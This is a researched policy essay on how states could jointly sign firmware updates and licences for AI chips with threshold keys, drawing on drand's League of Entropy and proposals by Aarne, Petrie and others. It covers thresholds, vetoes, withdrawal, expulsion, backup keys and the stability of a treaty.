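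Infrequent signing lets holders keep their shares offline, where a thief cannot reach them over the network, but a share can also be lost without anyone noticing. In a group that signs every six months, a share that fails at a random moment goes unnoticed for three months on average. Quicknet, by comparison, produces about 5.3 million rounds in six months. Even the next signing may not reveal the loss if the parties stop collecting partial signatures once they have the t needed to sign.

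Monthly drills would cut the average delay to about two weeks if every holder took part. The parties would have to sign a test message that no chip would accept as firmware, for example by using a different domain separation tag. A drill shows that a share works, but not that the government holding it will agree to the next update.

Having to review the content of each update would also slow emergency fixes. League members could install Randamu's fix for the 2025 flaw without negotiating. Reviewers in several countries might need weeks to approve a fix for a chip, and anyone who knew of the flaw could exploit it in the meantime. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring fewer approvals for small changes, such as adjusting a number within an agreed range. This is simple with separate signatures, because the chip can require a different number of them for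 each kind of change. A shared key has a single threshold, so each level of approval would need its own shared key, with separate key ceremonies and another public key on the chip.

A bad firmware signature could also do permanent damage. If an update broke a chip's ability to accept updates, the parties could not fix the chip with another update. They could limit the damage by testing each update on a few chips first. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief with one key could not unlock them all. But every extra key needs its own ceremonies, and the League's operators grew tired of resharing just a few keys.

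Joint signers of chip updates could have opposed interests, a problem the League has never faced. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign the fix, leaving it the only state free of the rules. If firmware also expired, the same refusal could shut down everyone else's chips. They think that even the possibility of falling so far behind could make an agreement built on enforced rules unacceptable to important states. They also mention the opposite view, that a veto is desirable because AI development affects everyone and should need every major power's consent. The League's good record is no evidence either way, because its members had so little to gain by refusing to sign.

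### Late updates and expired licences

If the parties fail to agree on an ordinary update, the chips keep running the old code. Any known flaw the update would have fixed remains, which may be dangerous, but no data centre stops. With a licence, however, the chip needs a new signed licence at intervals, and it slows down or stops if the parties fail to sign one.

A group that signs only updates can therefore work much as ICANN does, with offline shares and a few meetings a year. A group that signs licences has to finish before the old ones run out:

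| Licence lasts | Parties renew it every | Longest outage that stops no chips | Longest wait before a refusal stops every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 23 hours | 1 day |

The two right-hand columns rise together because an accidental outage and a deliberate refusal have the same effect on a chip. Long licences protect hospitals and businesses when a server fails, but they also give a violator months to finish a forbidden training run.

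The length of the worst outage matters more than average uptime. A group with 99% uptime is down for 3.65 days a year. If all that downtime came in one outage, chips with week-long licences would keep running, but chips with day-long licences would all stop for more than two and a half days.

Petrie's off-switch would be especially demanding because it spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each needs its own licences. With a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day, the parties would have to make about 23,000 signatures a second. Each block's allowance also resets to zero when the power goes off, so a data centre recovering from a power cut would need new licences before it could do any work. The signing network would have to be as reliable as the League's and produce signatures far more often.

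People could not judge each of those requests. The parties would have to agree on a list of permitted chips and let machines sign on their behalf. They could also use their joint key to approve a short-lived key for one licensing server, much as ICANN's root key approves Verisign's operational keys. Whoever ran that server could license any chip until the key expired.

Regulators could instead issue licences in advance, but owners might stockpile them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* also notes that a current chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used licences. At one bit per licence, a chip with 60 spare bits could use one licence a month for five years.

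A treaty can also make chips stop working if an update is late. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes licences that may specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip running an older version stops working. Aarne and Petrie get the same effect by making each update expire, for example after three months. Owners then cannot ignore new rules, but a deadlock among the parties could shut down everyone's chips.

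Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the current version when all of them cannot agree on a new one. This creates another opening for fraud, because after everyone has agreed to stricter rules, a few approvers could secretly extend the old version and use it in their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. A possible defence is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

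A deadlock would also do less harm if chips kept working at reduced capacity instead of stopping. Ansari describes a design from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Aarne and Petrie suggest permanent baseline rules that would allow small jobs. They also consider having chips accept a licence from any one of several major states. No single state could then switch off the others' chips, but any of them could keep a violator's chips running.

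### A public key fixed in silicon

When a blockchain changes its beacon, its developers can send out the new public key in a software release, as Filecoin's did in 2024. Petrie would instead build the key into each chip's circuits, in memory that nobody can rewrite. This stops an owner from substituting their own key, but the parties couldn't replace it either if something went wrong.

The best argument for a threshold signature on chips is that resharing lets states join or leave while the public key on the chip stays the same. A chip that stored a fixed list of the original approvers could not accommodate such changes. The design in the flexHEG reports avoids this problem by letting an update change the list, but the old approvers have to sign that update, and the chip needs secure, rewritable memory.

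Resharing cannot help if too few shares survive. Chips that need licences would then stop for good, and chips that need only updates would keep their last version forever. Resharing also cannot help if someone obtains the whole key, because the thief could free every chip from its controls. A mathematical break of the kind warned about in December 2026 would have the same effect, and the parties would have to replace the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Changing only the key would need less development, but new chips would still take years to displace the old ones.

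Designers can prepare for this by putting spare public keys on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has a way to revoke keys, but revoking one helps only if the chip has another valid key. Petrie recommends using several algorithms, some resistant to quantum computers, in different security blocks, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks. But the chip can't calculate correctly without all of its blocks, so losing the signing key for one algorithm could disable it. If the chip instead accepted any one of several keys, it would still work if one key were lost, but an attacker would need to break only the weakest algorithm.

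The small security blocks are also poorly suited to checking drand's signatures. Petrie's design uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme whose circuit needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. The pairing check that drand's signatures require would need a much larger circuit. However, a group signing jointly with ECDSA usually has to exchange several rounds of messages. The separate guarantee processor in flexHEG has more capacity and could check five ML-DSA signatures, which would add only about 12 kilobytes to an update at the scheme's smallest signature size. The compact signatures that suit a beacon would be only a minor benefit for updates that come twice a year.

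The parties also have to make sure the factory puts the right public key into the chips, because a chip with a different one would accept updates signed by whoever held the matching secret key. Aarne and Petrie suggest randomly selecting one in every thousand finished devices and imaging its circuits in detail. If a factory included 1,000 altered chips, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 10,000 altered chips, it would be above 99.99%.

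## Choosing members, thresholds and exit rules for a treaty

Even with the right public key on every chip, the parties would have to decide who holds shares of the matching private key. Petrie and colleagues leave this open. In their design, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set a chip's rules. The League's record helps with some of the choices, but its members never had to plan for rival governments holding shares of the same key.

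### Nine shares in three blocs

Suppose three blocs of states hold four, three and two of nine shares. Each bloc's shares count as one decision, however many ministries or laboratories keep them, because the same governments can order their use. If there are n holders with one share each, and t must take part to sign, signing stops when n − t + 1 refuse. Aarne and Petrie, who write k for the threshold, give n − k, which is one too low because the remaining k holders can still sign.

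| Threshold | Who can sign | Who has a veto | Shares that can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two blocs | Nobody | 4 |
| 6 | The largest bloc with either of the others | The largest bloc | 3 |
| 7 | The two largest blocs | The two largest blocs | 2 |
| 8 | All three together | Every bloc | 1 |
| 9 | All three together | Every bloc | 0 |

The number of shares is a poor guide to influence. At a threshold of five, the bloc with four shares has no more say than the bloc with two, because each needs one partner. At a threshold of seven, the smallest bloc's consent no longer matters, because the other two can sign without it and neither can sign with only its help. A state negotiating for shares should check which combinations of blocs can sign.

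The right threshold depends on whether a wrong signature would be worse than a missing one. For firmware updates it would be, because one bad update could permanently free or disable every chip, while a missing signature leaves the chips running the old code. The parties would also notice a deadlock at once, but they might never discover a secret signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that anyone can prove an update was signed by showing the signature, but proving that nobody signed one would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

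This suggests a threshold of eight in the example, which gives every bloc a veto. The League's threshold of 12 out of 22 shares is a poor model, because colluding beacon members can predict the beacon's values but cannot change them. Licences, however, need a lower threshold, and therefore a separate key, because chips stop when a renewal is late.

Aarne and Petrie note that if every bloc has a veto, the bloc least worried about AI in effect decides how strict the rules are, and that adding approvers usually makes this worse. If each bloc had an 80% chance of approving a new restriction, independently of the others, three blocs would all approve it 51% of the time and six blocs only 26% of the time. The parties cannot easily set a lower threshold for urgent fixes, because a chip cannot reliably distinguish a fix from an update that loosens the rules.

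Without a veto, a state would have to trust the others not to combine against it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of an update that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. They also suggest that a state might do without a veto if it cannot tell whether it will be the one outvoted, because it may welcome a check on whichever state becomes too powerful.

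### A threshold inside each state

At a threshold of eight, two failed smart cards would stop all signing. The parties can keep every veto and tolerate more failures by nesting one threshold inside another. Each bloc gets a single share of the joint key, and all three blocs must sign. Each bloc then divides its share among three officers, any two of whom can use it.

The arithmetic is the same as before. Suppose a bloc's share is 10, modulo 11. It draws the line 10 + 2x and gives its officers 1, 3 and 5. When officers 1 and 2 sign, the bloc combines their signatures as

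σ_1^2 · σ_2^(−1) = H(m)^(2·1 − 3) = H(m)^(−1) = H(m)^10

This is exactly the partial signature that a single holder of the 10 would have made, so the other blocs and the chips need no changes.

Suppose each of the nine officers has a 5% chance of being unavailable on the day of signing, independently of the others:

| Scheme | Chance that signing fails | Shares a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of nine | 1 − 0.95^9 − 9 · 0.05 · 0.95^8 = 7.1% | 8 |
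| Two of three officers in every bloc | 1 − (1 − 0.00725)³ = 2.2% | 6, two from each bloc |

Here 0.00725 is the chance that a bloc loses at least two of its three officers. The nested scheme fails less than a third as often but gives up some protection against theft. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar arrangement in which smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver, which would give them a stake in the agreement.

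Outsiders cannot check how a bloc keeps its share. A government could promise a two-of-three rule and leave the whole share on one minister's computer. Resharing also becomes harder, because the officers would have to deal the bloc's share jointly without assembling it. The League gives each node an ordinary share, so we can't learn from its record how well nesting works.

Separate signatures would be simpler if there were few parties. Each bloc could have its own threshold key, and the chip would check three signatures. A bloc could then replace an officer without involving its rivals, though the chip would need a way to update its list of keys when the parties changed.

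### When a state leaves

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The withdrawing party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it lifted the suspension and argued that it had only one day left to wait. Other governments replied that it had to give a new three months' notice. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether it is still a party.

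Diplomats have left that question open for more than two decades. A signing group could not, because every resharing needs a definite list of who receives shares. A chip treaty should therefore specify that suspending a withdrawal notice cancels it, and that a new notice restarts the full notice period. It should also name the date on which a departing state stops receiving shares and the body that confirms it. A state could still dispute the result, but the remaining members would know which list to use.

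The members could reshare during the notice period if they have enough shares without the departing state. Suppose the bloc with four of the nine shares leaves. At a threshold of five, the other two blocs have exactly enough shares to reshare, but at any higher threshold they need the departing bloc's help. The lower threshold also makes the old shares more dangerous, because they still work together. The departing bloc would need only one more share from the same epoch to sign alone at a threshold of five, compared with four more at a threshold of eight.

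Equal blocs make departures easier to handle. If three blocs held three shares each and the threshold were six, any two could reshare without the third, and the departing bloc's old shares would be three short of the threshold. But no bloc would have a veto, which the most powerful states might refuse to accept.

| Response to a withdrawal | Effect on the old share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
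| Resharing | It stops working with the new shares | It still works with other old shares |
| Shares in secure hardware | The device erases it during the handover | The departing state can disconnect the device first |
| New public key | It becomes worthless once chips drop the old key | Chips may have no way to learn a new key |

The parties would do best to combine these measures. They could keep shares in secure hardware from the start, reshare when a state gives notice, and put a new public key on the next generation of chips. The League has tried resharing and new keys but not secure hardware. Its members voted to retire fastnet in 2023, and Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* describes a plan to close the equivalent test network first, as a rehearsal.

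#### The chips left behind

Unlike a member that leaves the League, a state that left a chip treaty would still have data centres full of chips that depend on the group's public key. It would lose its say over updates, and the remaining members could let its licences run out.

The treaty could promise every departing state a final update that puts the state's own key on its chips when the notice period ends. This would let states withdraw and keep using their chips, but it would also let a state planning to break the rules free its chips by giving three months' notice. Without such a promise, a state could withdraw only by replacing its chips.

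Aarne and Petrie see an advantage in this slower exit. A state that can make its own chips could resume production without the controls, but the others would have time to react. They also suggest dividing the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make the chips alone. This would make the treaty more stable once it was in force, but it could deter governments from joining.

### Removing a member against its will

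Any group of existing shareholders that meets the threshold can carry out a resharing, and so can expel a member. At a threshold of five, the blocs with three and two shares could remove the bloc with four. drand's software would allow this, because the new group would have five nodes, as many as the old threshold. It would also let the new group set its threshold at three. If the bloc with two shares agreed to that, the bloc with three could then sign alone.

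The two blocs could already sign anything without the third, so expelling it would give them no immediate new power over the chips. Expulsion would shut the third bloc out of later decisions, though, and the chips would not detect the change because their public key would stay the same.

A treaty should make expulsion harder than signing. Any member could propose it, but the ceremony could start only after a published finding of a serious violation, a period for the accused state to respond, and the consent of, say, seven of the nine holders. Replacing a state's broken device should need only the ordinary threshold. If the two procedures were the same, a routine repair could become a dispute over membership.

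A threshold key cannot enforce the requirement of seven approvals, because five holders who ignored the treaty could still reshare the key. Chips that count separate signatures could enforce it by requiring more signatures for updates that change the list of approvers than for other updates. If the parties fear expulsion more than they value a permanent public key, they should choose separate signatures. With a threshold key, the best substitute might be secure hardware that refuses to deal new shares until it has received seven approvals, but nobody is known to have tried this for this purpose.

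The League's experience is of little help here, because there is no public record of a member that fought its removal.

### Rules for running the group

Most of the League's troubles came from neglected nodes, tired operators and shared software. The table lists rules that might have prevented them. Where the League lacked a rule, the value in the table is an inference from what went wrong.

| Rule | The League's experience | Evidence |
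|---|---|---|
| Scheduled test signatures | Every round tests the working shares | Tried, but only at a beacon's pace |
| Repair at a minimum number of spares | The test network fell from five spares to one | Lacked |
| Approval windows of several days | It announced a week-long ceremony in 2024 | Tried, with few published results |
| Independent implementations | A second program is still in beta | Lacked in practice |
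| Assured funding | The current grants end in December 2026 | Lacked |
| Secretariat without shares | The steward runs three production nodes | Lacked |
| Spare key of another algorithm | All its networks use pairing-friendly curves | Lacked |

#### Testing and repairing shares

The first test should take place before any factory puts the public key on a chip. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes ten programs for distributed key generation that let one participant raise the threshold without anyone noticing. The attacker deals from a polynomial with too many terms. In the earlier example, member 3 could use 1 + 8x + x² instead of 1 + 8x. The three shares would become 0, 6 and 3, and members 1 and 2 would compute 2·0 − 6 ≡ 5 (mod 11) instead of the correct value, 7. Signing would then require all three members.

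With enough extra terms, the threshold would exceed the number of holders, and nobody could sign an update for the chips. The programs could have prevented this by counting each dealer's commitments. The parties can also catch it by making test signatures with exactly t shares. Later tests should check every holder's partial signature separately.

The treaty should also say when lost shares require a resharing. With nine shares and a threshold of six, the group starts with three spares and could schedule a resharing when it is down to two. With a threshold of eight, losing a single share would have to trigger one, which is another reason to nest the shares. A state might deliberately go offline to force a resharing and reopen old arguments, so an automatic resharing should give new shares to the same holders and keep the same threshold.

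#### Time to approve

McClurg promised the League's members a week for future ceremonies. Governments would need at least that long, since an officer may have to wait for reviewers and a minister. But any state that wanted to delay could use the whole window every time. Emergency fixes would need a shorter window and reviewers on call.

The treaty must also specify how to count a party that does not respond. In drand, the leader can go ahead without hearing from everyone. This is convenient when volunteers forget to reply, but a government that has not answered may be objecting, so the parties should treat silence as a missing share and never as consent.

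#### Separate software

The case for independently written programs rests on the 2025 flaw in the software that every League member ran. The best argument against relying on such programs is Trail of Bits' finding that separate teams had left out the same simple check. Independent programs still protect against a backdoor from one supplier, which rival states may fear more than an honest mistake.

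Aarne and Petrie apply the idea to the chip itself. Each bloc would design and make its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. If either bloc used a backdoor in its own processor, the other's processor would expose it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would be tolerable. However, an innocent difference in results would also lock the device, so a bug in either processor could stop a data centre.

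#### Money and a secretariat

The League's steward has to compete for its budget. In August 2026, Filecoin funded 19 of 81 applications, and drand received $31,000, about 2% of the money. A treaty group should secure its funding several years ahead, ideally for as long as the chips will be in service. That would make it harder for a large contributor to get its way by threatening to stop paying, though governments rarely like to give up control of money so early.

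A secretariat could keep the list of holders, schedule tests, publish the number of spares and warn members when a repair is due. It should hold no shares, so that a government could not gain a vote by pressuring its staff. It also should not write the only software, because that would give it more influence over the key than any holder has.

Current drand software would not let such a body lead a ceremony, because the leader has to include its own node in the proposal and that node must remain in the group. The parties could take turns as leader while the secretariat handled the preparations, or change the software. Taking turns is simpler, but it would sometimes put a hostile state in charge of starting or aborting the ceremony.

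#### A spare key that fails differently

A spare key is useful only if it is on the chip before the main key fails. When Buterin questioned BLS12-381 in December 2026, Ethereum had not chosen a replacement for its validators' signatures or set a deadline for switching, according to EconoTimes. A key on a second pairing-friendly curve would be a poor spare, because the Ethereum Foundation warned about BN254, another such curve, the same day.

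Lattices are a more promising choice, but their security is not certain. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers, examines a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind ML-DSA. Against the current standard, the attack needs far more computation than older methods, which are already impractical. But the group expects the attack to improve, and it encourages designers to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to make each one quick to replace.

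For chips, the parties could enrol three keys, one based on elliptic curves, one on lattices and one on hash functions, and require valid signatures under any two. The chips would then stay safe if someone broke one scheme and stay usable if the parties lost one key. With only two keys, the chips could be protected against a broken scheme by requiring both signatures, or against a lost key by requiring either one, but not against both problems.

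This arrangement is untested, and it triples the number of keys that officers have to look after. The hash-based key would probably have to be a set of separate national keys, because partial hash-based signatures are hard to combine. The arrangement also would not resolve a political deadlock, since the same governments would control all three keys.

### Whether states would accept a joint key

Sceptics can argue that no threshold would satisfy a powerful state. If the other members can sign without it, they can change the rules on its chips. Giving it a veto would mean giving its rivals one too, and any of them could then block a fix it needs. A government that regards AI as vital to its security might refuse both arrangements, even if the key ceremonies worked well.

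Aarne and Petrie answer that governments would compare joint control with other forms of control. The United States already restricts and monitors chip exports, and Aarne and Petrie expect major governments to impose some oversight if those governments come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology. A state that buys foreign chips may already depend on firmware that only the vendor can sign, and the vendor's government may be able to influence what the vendor signs. A joint key with a veto would give the buying state a say in what is signed, which it does not have now.

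This reply is persuasive to countries that import their chips and have little influence over the maker. It is much less persuasive to the country where the vendor is based, which would have to give up an advantage, and to a country that can make good enough chips itself. It is least persuasive to the United States and China, the states whose consent matters most.

States also have an alternative to both vendor control and joint signing. They could use the chips only to verify what each side is doing, and respond to violations by other means. Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds of agreement with a simple model. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth W, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is d, and the first side to break the agreement has a chance p of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, then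 staying in the agreement is better when

W · (1 − d) · p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 (W) and d is 10%, a state should stay unless breaking away first would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If W is 2, that minimum falls to 56%. These numbers are guesses, but the model shows why the length of a cheater's head start matters so much.

Aarne and Petrie therefore judge that verification would probably be more stable than enforced rules. After a violation, the other side could lift its own limits at once, whereas under enforced rules it would first have to find a way to free its chips. With a joint key, its ability to do so depends on the threshold. If five of nine members must sign, the two honest blocs could approve a release without the cheater, but if eight must sign, the cheater could veto the release and keep their chips restricted while its own ran without limits.

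Aarne and Petrie also describe a weaker agreement that might be easier to accept, in which the rules can only become more permissive. The chips would start with strict limits, and owners could choose whether to install each jointly signed update. No state would have to fear that the others would impose a harsher rule on its chips, and if the signers deadlocked, the limits everyone had already accepted would stay in place. However, nobody could force an owner to install a security fix, so a flaw in the first version could last as long as the chips did.
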